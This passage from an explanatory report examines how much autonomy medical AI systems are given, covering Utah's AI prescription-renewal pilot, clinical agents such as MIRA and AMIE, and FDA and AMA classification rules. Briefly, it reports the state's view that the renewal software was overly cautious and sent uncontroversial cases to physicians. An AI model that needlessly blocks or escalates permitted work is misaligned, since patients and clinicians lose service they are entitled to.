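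If nobody answers, the pump should call the covering nurse, then the nurse in charge and the doctor on duty. If blood sugar is high while the pump waits for a response, continuing insulin at the maximum permitted rate is probably safer than stopping it. If blood sugar is falling towards a dangerous level, the pump should reduce or stop the insulin, because very low blood sugar can injure the brain. If the sensor has failed, the pump can't detect whether blood sugar is high or falling. Clinicians have to choose a fallback for each kind of failure in advance, and a failed sensor may require a very short time limit before someone checks the patient's blood sugar by hand.

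The University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation* advises hospitals to write a handover procedure and rehearse it in simulations and on the ward to find out whether staff can follow it. A rehearsal at 2 a.m., with one nurse on a break, would be more informative than one at midday. The pump's autonomy level specifies that a human is the backup, but the level stays the same even if that person is away from the bed or has never met the patient.

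### When a doctor sets the target

Closed-loop systems for surgery, such as the sedation machines described earlier, avoid several of these problems. Festor and colleagues also cite prototypes that control blood pressure. In its simplest form, such a controller calculates

new rate = old rate + k × (target − measured value).

If the target blood pressure is 70 and the reading is 64, the controller gives more vasopressor. The constant *k* determines how strongly it reacts. Real controllers are more complicated, because a drug takes time to work and reacting too strongly makes the pressure swing up and down.

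Evaluators can measure how long the patient stayed near the clinician's target and how far the pressure strayed from it, and they have the result by the end of the operation. The AI Clinician is optimized for survival at 90 days, which is what patients care about, but evaluators can't check any single dose against that outcome.

The backup is also in a much better position, because the anaesthetist is in the room, watches the same monitor and set the target. The insulin pump falls between these two cases. Like the surgical systems, it has a measurable goal and a continuous signal, but it is meant to run without anyone watching it.

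A controller that keeps the reading on target can still harm the patient if the reading is wrong. Hospitals often measure blood pressure through a tube in an artery, connected to a sensor that must be level with the heart. If the sensor slips 10 cm below the heart, the reading is about 7 mm Hg too high, and the controller will reduce a vasopressor that the patient needs. The controller's formula cannot detect this error, though an anaesthetist may notice that the sensor has slipped.

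The target can also be wrong, and in sepsis this is the harder problem. A hospital could have a doctor set a blood pressure target every few hours and a controller maintain it. The controller would be fairly easy to test, but the doctor would still make the disputed decision about the target. The doctor would also still choose between fluid and vasopressor, the decision the AI Clinician's developers wanted to improve.

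## Renewing prescriptions without a physician in Utah

Doctronic, an American company, has a chatbot that renews prescriptions for people in Utah. MedAware and similar programs only check a doctor's order, but Doctronic's software takes on a decision that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Utah allows this as a supervised trial. At first, physicians must approve each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. If the results are good enough, physicians will eventually review only a small sample.

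The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the company and two state agencies signed it in October 2025. The first renewals followed in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). The program became widely known in January 2026.

### What the state waived

Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to act against the company for unlicensed practice, as long as the software only renews existing prescriptions and follows the agreed procedure. Utah did not give the software a medical licence. The division also waived some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.

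A physician's name still goes on every renewal, but the division promised not to discipline physicians who rely on the software, only lend their name as prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and federal law applies. The agreement was for 12 months, so the state had to decide in October 2026 whether to extend it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) still described the service as open in November.

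### How a renewal works

The agreement and Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) describe these steps:

1. The patient confirms that she is in Utah, chooses a drug and a pharmacy, uploads an identity document and a selfie, and pays $4.
2. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches hers.
3. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a physician.
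4. It asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests she should have had.
5. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

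The original list had 192 medicines in nine groups. It included common drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives, vitamin C and melatonin. The state later removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and a headache medicine containing butalbital, which probably explains why some sources count 190 or 191. The software cannot renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose.

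### Three phases of physician review

The phases resemble steps on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale.

| Phase | Physician's part | Length in the signed agreement | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviews every renewal before the pharmacy gets it | First 250 patients | 5: the computer acts if the human approves |
| 2 | Reviews every renewal after the software has sent it | Next 1,000 patients | 7: the computer acts, then informs the human |
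| 3 | Reviews 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Rest of the pilot | 8: the computer acts and informs the human on request |

In all three phases, physicians also handle the cases that the software passes to them. The software's control increases with each phase, but the drugs, the patients and the information it receives stay largely the same.

Sources disagree about what the 250 refers to. The signed agreement and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) count patients, Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* counts cases, and Deseret News (2026) reports 250 prescriptions in each of the nine drug groups. They differ because the state changed the rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The whole pilot was originally due to advance after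 250 prescriptions, but now each group advances separately, after 250 of its own prescriptions have been filled and only with the office's approval. The office mentions no change to the 1,000 patients in phase 2.

The change matters for safety because the list includes the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of vitamins and blood pressure tablets could have allowed the software to renew these drugs before a physician had checked a single renewal of either one. The new rule requires 250 prescriptions in each of nine groups, or 2,250 in total. This is still fairly coarse, because the cardiovascular group contains about 40 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average only about six per drug.

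A sample of 250 renewals can also miss rare errors. If physicians find no serious errors in *n* renewals, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 250 renewals that limit is 1.2%, so a group could advance with no serious errors found even if the software made one in about every 83 renewals. For 1,250 renewals, the limit is 0.24%. Both limits assume that the physicians notice every serious error.

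### The medical board's letter

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. They had learned of it only after it started. They argued that every renewal needs a new clinical decision, because the patient may need a different dose, have side effects or a new drug interaction, or no longer benefit from the drug. A patient who keeps renewing without an assessment could stay on the wrong treatment for years.

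The state refused the next day. Officials replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that the software asked about side effects and interactions, and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the program's five-member oversight board consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors.

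The state's main argument applies only to phase 1, and the pilot is designed to move past that phase. In July, Perrone reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Even in phase 1, a physician who sees only the chatbot's questions and answers cannot make the full assessment the board described.

But many ordinary renewals do not meet the board's standard either. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent test results. The board compared the software with careful practice, while the state compared it largely with the care patients already get. Much of the dispute depends on which comparison is right. The board's seems better for a patient who would otherwise see her own doctor, and the state's for someone who would otherwise run out of tablets.

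### Access to the health record

On 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the software should be required to have access to the patient's electronic health record. Surescripts can show that a patient collected her tablets. Her health record may also show that her kidneys are getting worse, that her blood pressure is now too low, or that a hospital stopped the drug last month. One of the office's examples is a patient on an antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and may not mention it to the chatbot. Antidepressants can trigger mania in people with that condition.

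The office considered three options:

- Option A: require either access to the record or a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician, who would start a new record.
- Option B: recommend one of these, but let patients decline and ask them why.
- Option C: change nothing.

It chose option B, partly to protect access. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and they may benefit most from the service. But that figure probably overstates how much option A would have reduced access. Patients without a doctor could still have taken the free video appointment, so the rule would have excluded mainly people who refused one.

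The office also argued that other prescribers often have no better information. Emergency doctors and telehealth companies frequently work without a full record, and Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. But the office acknowledged that an emergency doctor can examine the patient, that a local pharmacist may know her, and that past records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a critic who notes that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while Doctronic's software cannot.

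The office's weakest argument is that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But later in the same memorandum, it asks for current laboratory results before the software renews apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, another drug that prevents clots. For chlorthalidone, which removes excess fluid, it asks for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit to a physician at day 90. The software could not enforce these conditions for a patient who declined to share her record, unless she supplied the results another way.

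Under the proposal, the software would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, new painkillers and planned operations before renewing a drug that prevents clots. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. These questions should catch problems that patients notice, but they could miss declining kidney function, which often causes no symptoms until late.

The state later told the medical board that it had improved the requirements for health records, according to Utah's undated presentation *Healthcare AI*.

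### Missing results and divided responsibility

In August 2026, JAMA Internal Medicine published *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* by Jaiswal, Gorijavolu, Hernandez-Boussard and Celi. According to Nonalgorithmic, they found nothing in public materials showing that Doctronic's system had access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. They wrote that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not receive.

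Lisinopril, for example, can raise potassium in the blood, which can disturb the heart's rhythm. A patient with high potassium may feel well, give reassuring answers and have a regular pharmacy record. That information contains no conflict that would prompt the software to call a physician. A physician reviewing the same information would probably approve the renewal too, which would count in the pilot as agreement between the physician and the AI.

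Jaiswal and colleagues also object that responsibility is spread too widely. In an ordinary renewal, a patient can complain about a named clinician who has a licence and an insurer. With Doctronic, responsibility may lie with the developer, a physician who reviewed an earlier batch of requests, the state agency, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms of service. Jaiswal and colleagues report that the terms denied any physician–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration.

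In its May memorandum, the state had already proposed that Doctronic delete a clause disclaiming liability for malpractice and stop applying its damages cap to renewals. The cap was $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200.

The state now says that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry malpractice insurance or self-insure. It also says that a licensed clinician remains responsible and that clinicians' licensing standards are "untouched". For Doctronic, this is hard to reconcile with the promise not to discipline physicians who only lend their names. A patient could still sue, but the outcome would be uncertain. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, explained in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with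 a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled the company's liability, mostly because nobody has yet brought the question to them.

### Results from the first nine months

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained Doctronic's reports to the state, and the radio station KUER published the findings on 22 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians who looked at the case disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. The company reported 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events.

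The published figures do not show what happened to the other requests. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the software was overly cautious and often sent uncontroversial cases to doctors. Unnecessary referrals are safer than wrong renewals, but they reduce the work the software saves physicians.

How much the 97% figure means depends on how the company counted cases in which two physicians disagreed with each other. Suppose the first physician agreed with the AI in 91 of 100 cases, and a second physician reviewed the other nine and agreed with the AI in six. If one physician's agreement is enough, the score is 97%.

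If second physicians had read all 100 cases and also disagreed in nine, including the three where both disagreed, at least one physician would have disagreed in

9 + 9 − 3 = 15

cases. A stricter rule that required both to agree would then give 85%. A second opinion is a reasonable way to settle a disagreement, but the looser rule could only raise the score, because nobody would seek a second opinion when the first physician agreed.

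The state's presentation to the board reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging evidence about the software's judgement but much weaker evidence that the renewals were safe, because the clinicians and the software could agree simply because they all lacked the same test result.

If the 13 flagged cases were among the fewer than 600 completed renewals, they made up more than 2%. In phase 1, a physician could stop such a renewal before it reached the pharmacy. If the software renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month in phase 3 and the rate stayed the same, about 22 of them would raise these concerns, and a review of 5% to 10% of renewals would find only one or two.

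About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the reported disagreements as posing from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the office thought its safeguards would protect typical users. Ten volunteer clinicians were later reviewing the company's data for the state.

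There was little evidence of benefit at that point. The office planned to measure most benefits in later phases and had only anecdotes about convenience, such as service at night and in several languages. In its proposal, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. The company's own scientists wrote that study, and it tested diagnosis, not decisions about whether someone should continue a heart drug for another 90 days.

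The definition of the threshold affects how many groups could have reached it. The state counts filled prescriptions. If only the renewals that the AI completed count, at most two groups could have reached 250 by September. If requests counted instead, all nine groups could have passed 250, because 2,317 requests spread evenly would be about 257 each. It is unclear whether the state has let any group leave phase 1.

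### New pilots with narrower tasks

Utah has since approved more companies. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes pilots by Legion Health, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) also mentions physical therapy after childbirth. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion renews only psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as antidepressants.

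Nolla's software can diagnose acne and recommend a first treatment as well as renew prescriptions. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) describes this as the first state-regulated route to initial prescriptions by AI. The software's domain is much smaller than Doctronic's. It treats only adults with milder acne, excludes anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, and can prescribe creams and gels but no tablets. In the first stage, two physicians must approve every prescription. To advance, the software must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a rule that should have stopped it.

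Nolla's software would rank at least as high as Doctronic's in the same phase on most autonomy scales, because it chooses a treatment instead of continuing one. But a poorly chosen acne cream usually causes less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner, and a patient can stop using the cream if her skin reacts. Nolla's pilot could therefore be safer even though its software has a larger part in the decision.

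### The FDA and federal bills

Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic plans to expand to other states, according to Nonalgorithmic, so the FDA's position could soon matter outside Utah.

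The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) would change federal law to allow an AI system to qualify as a prescriber if state law authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Under H.R. 238, Doctronic would need more than Utah's temporary promise not to enforce its rules. The states and the FDA would have to decide which patients an AI system may treat and whether it must see their test results, because the bill does not specify either.

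## Medical agents with a broad range of tasks

Doctronic's software renews prescriptions and does little else. A medical agent could take a patient's history, order tests, interpret the results and propose treatment, all in one visit. As with the heart-recording patch, no single level of control fits such an agent. Its operating conditions are also harder to state, because its users choose the task and the agent chooses some of the data it reads.

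### How an agent works in a health record

An agent of this kind is a language model that can use software tools. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, tested agents on 100 tasks adapted from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Each agent worked in a realistic record system and repeated a simple loop:

1. It reads an instruction that gives its role, the patient, the date and the work to deliver.
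2. It requests part of the record, such as recent laboratory results. It sees only the parts it requests.
3. It uses the reply to plan its next step, which is often another request.
4. It writes back to the record by creating a prescription, referral or test order, and saves a note with its assessment and plan.

A task took 27 tool calls on average, which gave an agent many chances to make a mistake. If each call succeeded 97% of the time and any failure ruined the task, the agent would complete 0.97²⁷, or about 44%, of its tasks. Not every failed call ruins a real task, but the best of the 12 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, still completed only 46%. It completed 28% of tasks on all three attempts.

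If every task had the same 46% chance of success, only about 10% would have succeeded three times in a row. The model must therefore have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others, and a hospital would need to know which ones. These scores date from May 2026, and newer models probably do better.

### MIRA in a simulated emergency department

In June 2026, Nature published *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* by Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues. Their agent, MIRA, runs on older OpenAI models. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes how the researchers recreated more than 500 real cases in a simulated emergency department. A second AI agent played the patient, answering from the documented history. MIRA could question this patient, order and interpret tests, prescribe drugs, schedule operations and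 decide whether to admit them. It had 11 tools and more than 85,000 possible actions.

MIRA and the comparison doctors worked through 311 of the cases under the same conditions. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, MIRA made the correct diagnosis in 87.8% of cases, four specialists in 78.1%, and a mixed group of specialists and residents (doctors still in training) in 71.1%. MIRA did best on appendicitis and worst on pneumonia.

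MIRA's performance also depended on the task. Topol, in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, reports that all but one of its 468 drug orders (99.8%) were appropriate and safe. But MIRA ordered the correct procedure, such as removing an inflamed appendix, only 53.5% of the time. The specialists did worse, at 38.3%. Even so, MIRA's diagnostic score is a poor guide to whether it should book operations.

MIRA missed no patient who needed admission, but it admitted more patients than the doctors did, which makes misses less likely. It also ordered about twice as many blood tests as they did, but fewer scans. An outside expert in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) points out that the extra information could explain some of the higher accuracy.

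The simulation probably made the work easier than it would be in a hospital. Everything was in text, the records were clean and complete, and the cases covered only eight conditions. A simulated patient may also answer more clearly than someone in pain. The records come from a public database, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

A sandbox also leaves out the consequences of an order. Nobody had to draw blood for extra tests, and no patient got worse after a wrong decision. No doctor took over a half-finished case from MIRA, so the study did not test the handover or whether a busy doctor would notice a mistake.

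### A physician who decides later

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's guardrailed AMIE, which collects the patient's history but leaves the decision to a physician. The system interviews the patient by text chat without giving a diagnosis or any advice specific to that patient. A second agent checks each reply for such advice and rewrites it if necessary. After the interview, the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reviews and edits both, then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up.

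The researchers tested this with actors in 60 scenarios. Two groups of clinicians did the same job under the same rules, and experienced physicians reviewed everyone's work without knowing who had done it.

| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
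| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |

The clinicians were at a disadvantage because they had no training in this unusual way of working and physicians normally give advice as they go. Vedadi and colleagues caution against using the results to judge how clinicians perform in practice.

Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a case than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. But the reviewers' edits did not reliably improve AMIE's diagnoses, making them better in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worse in 13. Some edits had benefits that diagnostic ratings would not measure, such as correcting invented details or telling the patient to seek urgent care. The reviewers also had little training in this kind of review. Still, a hospital could not assume that a physician's approval makes this system's diagnoses more accurate.

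The physician also depends on the questions AMIE asked, and so has full authority over the decision but little control over the evidence for it. AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms on a prepared list, more than either group of clinicians. But by the time a reviewer notices a missing question, the patient has left the chat, and reviewers complained that the system gave them too few ways to contact the patient.

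### Two scales for agents

In a July 2026 survey, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, propose three levels for medical agents:

1. Assisted: the agent answers requests or fills in drafts, and a clinician confirms every decision.
2. Cooperative: the agent breaks a task into steps and uses tools by itself, but a clinician reviews the results before anyone acts on them.
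3. Fully autonomous: the agent runs a whole workflow, from checking image quality to scheduling follow-up, and calls a human only for exceptions.

They write that no current system fully reaches level 3. MIRA came close in its sandbox because it ordered tests and treatment without approval. Its developers want hospitals to use it as a co-pilot, with physicians responsible for the outcome, which would put the same software at level 2.

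*BehaviorSFT* (Kim, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the driving levels into six levels, from 0 to 5. The paper focuses on training language models to speak up without being asked, for example when a doctor wants to confirm a drug list that includes a drug the patient is allergic to. At level 2, the agent carries out specific tasks on request. At level 3, it volunteers suggestions, such as possible diagnoses, within an operational design domain. At level 4, it can make most decisions in that domain, such as adjusting a dose within set limits, for long periods without supervision. Level 5 covers every clinical task within a "defined scope".

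Kim and colleagues mention the operational design domain only at levels 3 and 4, whereas the driving standard requires stated conditions from level 1. The lower levels of medical autonomy need stated conditions too, because an agent that summarises laboratory results on request may work well with one hospital's records but leave out half the results at another.

Their scale also combines initiative with authority, although an agent can have one without the other. An agent that warns about an allergy unprompted but cannot change the order has initiative without authority. One that prescribes only on request, but doesn't need approval, has authority without initiative and is probably more dangerous.

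### Permission for each task

*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a proposal for kidney medicine, sets permissions by task instead of giving the whole agent a level.

| The agent's permission | Examples |
|---|---|
| Act alone | Monitor laboratory values, find missing tests, prepare draft notes, issue reminders |
| Act once a clinician confirms | Adjust a drug according to guidelines, request a kidney specialist's opinion |
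| Inform the clinician, who decides | Start or stop drugs that suppress the immune system, make risky changes to dialysis |

One agent could therefore send a reminder about an overdue blood test on its own but need approval for a drug order. Calling it "fully autonomous" would suggest that it changes dialysis treatment without approval, while "assisted" would hide that it sends reminders on its own.

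Even when each task has its own autonomy level, the stakes still need to be described. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026) rates 557 "skills", ready-made packages that equip an agent for a particular job, on a five-level scale. Among the skills at level 4, 29 had no clinical impact, 59 could influence clinical decisions, and 12 could drive them.

Automating paperwork can be riskier than it looks. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study, one participant warned that letting AI write patient histories straight into permanent records would eventually cause "terrible mistakes". A clinician can correct a draft before anyone relies on it, but if an invented allergy enters the record unchecked, a doctor may avoid the best antibiotic years later.

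A permission also has to match what the agent can actually do. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for agents in drug development, recommends judging risk by the actions an agent could take if its controls failed. If a hospital permits an agent only to send reminders but gives it a login that can also order drugs, a malfunction or an attacker could cause the agent to order them.

Removing a tool is safer than telling the model not to use it. The test system in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) has nine tools for reading the record and three for writing to it, so a hospital with a similar setup could withhold the writing tools without changing the model. The nephrology proposal also includes fixed rules that the model cannot override, such as a block on prescribing potassium when the patient's potassium level is above 5.5. The rule that AMIE must not give advice is harder to enforce by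 removing tools or adding fixed rules, because the system needs to talk to patients and people disagree about what counts as advice.

Human approval also has drawbacks. Health professionals interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* expected to remain responsible for work they had handed over, and to spend time monitoring it. A doctor who has to approve every reminder may have less attention for drug orders. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends placing human checks before serious or irreversible actions instead of adding a nominal review at the end.

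### When the task changes with each request

IDx-DR's domain can be described in one sentence, but a general agent's task can change with every request. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) examines a tool that answers open-ended questions about patients' records. Example requests include a summary of a patient's epilepsy treatment over time and a note on the latest hospital stay that is ready to go into the record. It isn't clear from either request when in the patient's care the answer will be used, so even the tool's place in the workflow is uncertain.

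The data vary too, because an agent's data depend on its own searches, while sepsis software uses a fixed list of inputs. An agent with access to the whole record can still prescribe penicillin to an allergic patient if it never looks up her allergies, so "has access to the record" is too vague a description. A hospital could instead specify what the agent must read before each kind of action, such as allergies and kidney function before an antibiotic order.

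Restricting MIRA to patients with the eight conditions in the study would also be difficult, because people arrive at an emergency department without a confirmed diagnosis. Someone with stomach pain may have appendicitis or a disease the study did not cover, and MIRA would have to make much of the diagnosis to determine whether the patient was within its domain. A workable limit would have to use facts that staff know when a patient arrives, such as age and main symptom. The researchers would then have to test MIRA on patients who fit that description, whatever illness they turn out to have.

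### Teammates or autonomous doctors

*Beyond autonomy* (2026), an April commentary in Diagnostic and Interventional Radiology, argues that developers should build AI teammates for doctors instead of autonomous AI doctors. AI would combine data, find patterns and write notes, while clinicians would provide context and ethical judgement and remain accountable. The best evidence for this approach comes from AI scribes, which draft notes from conversations with patients. In a randomised trial, they reduced documentation time and clinicians' exhaustion.

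The commentary's other evidence supports its conclusion less well. It cites a study in which researchers combined the best AI agent for each part of a diagnosis. The combination was right in 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for a system whose parts were weaker but worked together better. This is a good reason to test whole systems, but both consisted of AI agents, so the result does not show that adding a human would help. The commentary also cites research in which skilled clinicians abandoned correct judgements when AI disagreed, but an AI working alone would not have this problem.

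The case for more autonomy rests partly on access. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, write that conversational AI could greatly increase access to medical expertise. If a physician must approve every decision, the number of physicians still limits how many patients the system can serve. Having physicians review decisions later helps, but if this takes 40% less time per patient, the same physician hours would cover only about 1.7 times as many patients, which would not be enough for a region with almost no doctors.

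The other part of the case is how the systems performed in simulations. MIRA diagnosed more accurately than the specialists, and physicians' edits harmed AMIE's diagnoses more often than they improved them. But in an earlier study with real patients, doctors produced more practical and cost-effective plans than AMIE did, according to an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain.

The two sides are closer than their slogans make them sound. *Beyond autonomy* accepts that software can report normal chest X-rays by itself, because appropriate autonomy depends on the task. The MIRA and AMIE researchers do not claim that either system is ready to replace a doctor. The two sides disagree mainly over complex decisions, where the answer may depend on whether the patient would otherwise see a good doctor or nobody.

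Topol wants a randomised trial that compares AI alone, clinicians alone and the two together, but doubts that it will happen soon. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a trial of conversational AI with real patients. In the feasibility study that preceded it, a safety supervisor could interrupt the conversation, and the researchers counted the interruptions.

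## How law and payment rules draw the line

Regulators and insurers have to classify products before they know how well each one will work in a particular hospital. They usually start with the manufacturer's stated intended use. Some rules also depend on how much the clinician still decides, and others on the type of data or how ill the patient is.

MedAware and IDx-DR, both described in earlier sections, show the differences. MedAware flags unusual prescriptions and leaves the order to the doctor, while IDx-DR reports on diabetic eye disease without a doctor looking at the images. The placements below come from applying the published rules to these descriptions and are not regulators' decisions.

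### When advice is exempt in the United States

In December 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements.
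2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The conditions on images and medical information are about data, and the other two are about the user and her part in the decision. The guidance is not legally binding. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, makes a minor correction to the one the agency issued on 6 January.

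Whether the FDA regulates software as a device can depend on small changes in the data or on how much time a clinician has to act. The FDA counts a single blood glucose result as medical information but repeated readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses those readings is a device. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from her weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape FDA oversight. The same program stays under oversight if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours, even though a doctor makes the decision in both cases. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the basis of the advice and is more prone to automation bias.

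For the same reason, the FDA lists software as a device if it detects sepsis and alerts staff, even though such software is only at level 1 on Festor and colleagues' scale. The AI Clinician would presumably be a device too, since it recommends doses for patients whose blood pressure is failing.

To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the intended users and patients, the required inputs and their quality, and how they developed and tested the algorithm. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. Meeting a condition about the clinician's judgement therefore involves describing data, domain and workflow.

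The main change in 2026 is that the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The 2022 guidance clearly treated software that gave only one recommendation as a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics thought the 2022 version added conditions that the law did not contain.

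The agency is promising not to enforce, and it could withdraw that promise. The guidance gives examples of "clinically appropriate" but doesn't define it. A single recommendation is also easier for a doctor to accept without thinking than a list of three antibiotics, which at least requires her to choose one.

IDx-DR fails the test because it analyses an image. Software that only marks suspicious areas for a radiologist fails for the same reason, so the test does not separate assisted from autonomous image reading.

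It is harder to tell whether MedAware is exempt. The FDA's examples of exempt software include warnings about drug interactions and alerts that flag low potassium when a doctor orders digoxin, a heart drug. Those alerts are based on published knowledge that a doctor can look up. An outlier alert is based on how often doctors at certain hospitals have prescribed the same dose to similar patients, and the FDA wants recommendations to be based on well-understood and accepted sources. MedAware would have the best chance of exemption if it showed the doctor which facts about the patient made the order unusual and how the developers had tested the model.

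The alerts that MedAware raises after the pharmacy dispenses a drug, often because of new vital signs, are less likely to be exempt. The FDA generally does not count occasional vital signs as a pattern, but it does count hourly oxygen and heart rate readings. One product could therefore have an exempt function when the doctor writes the order and a regulated one afterwards. A version that blocked orders, like the pop-up in the Philadelphia trial, would also be less likely to be exempt, because exempt software must not replace or direct the clinician's judgement.

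### Billing categories from the American Medical Association

American doctors bill for their services with codes that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* sorts medical software into three categories so that the codes describe it consistently. The panel in charge of the codes revised the definitions in May 2026.

| Category | What the software produces | What the physician does |
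|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Clinically relevant data, with no new score or classification and no conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report |
| Augmentative | A new measure, such as a risk score, with no independent conclusion | Uses it in managing the patient |
| Autonomous, Level I | A definitive diagnosis or a specific recommendation | Decides whether to implement or reject it |
| Autonomous, Level II | A recommendation that will take effect | Has a reasonable opportunity to stop it first |
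| Autonomous, Level III | An action that starts automatically | Reviews performance and can intervene |

Level II resembles level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where a person has time to veto the computer's action. In the earlier wording of the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, software at this level offered an alert or an opportunity for override, but a physician might still have had to implement its output. The new wording makes it clearer that the action goes ahead unless somebody stops it. At Level III, the revision adds that physicians should oversee the software, typically over several interventions, to check whether treatment is meeting its goals.

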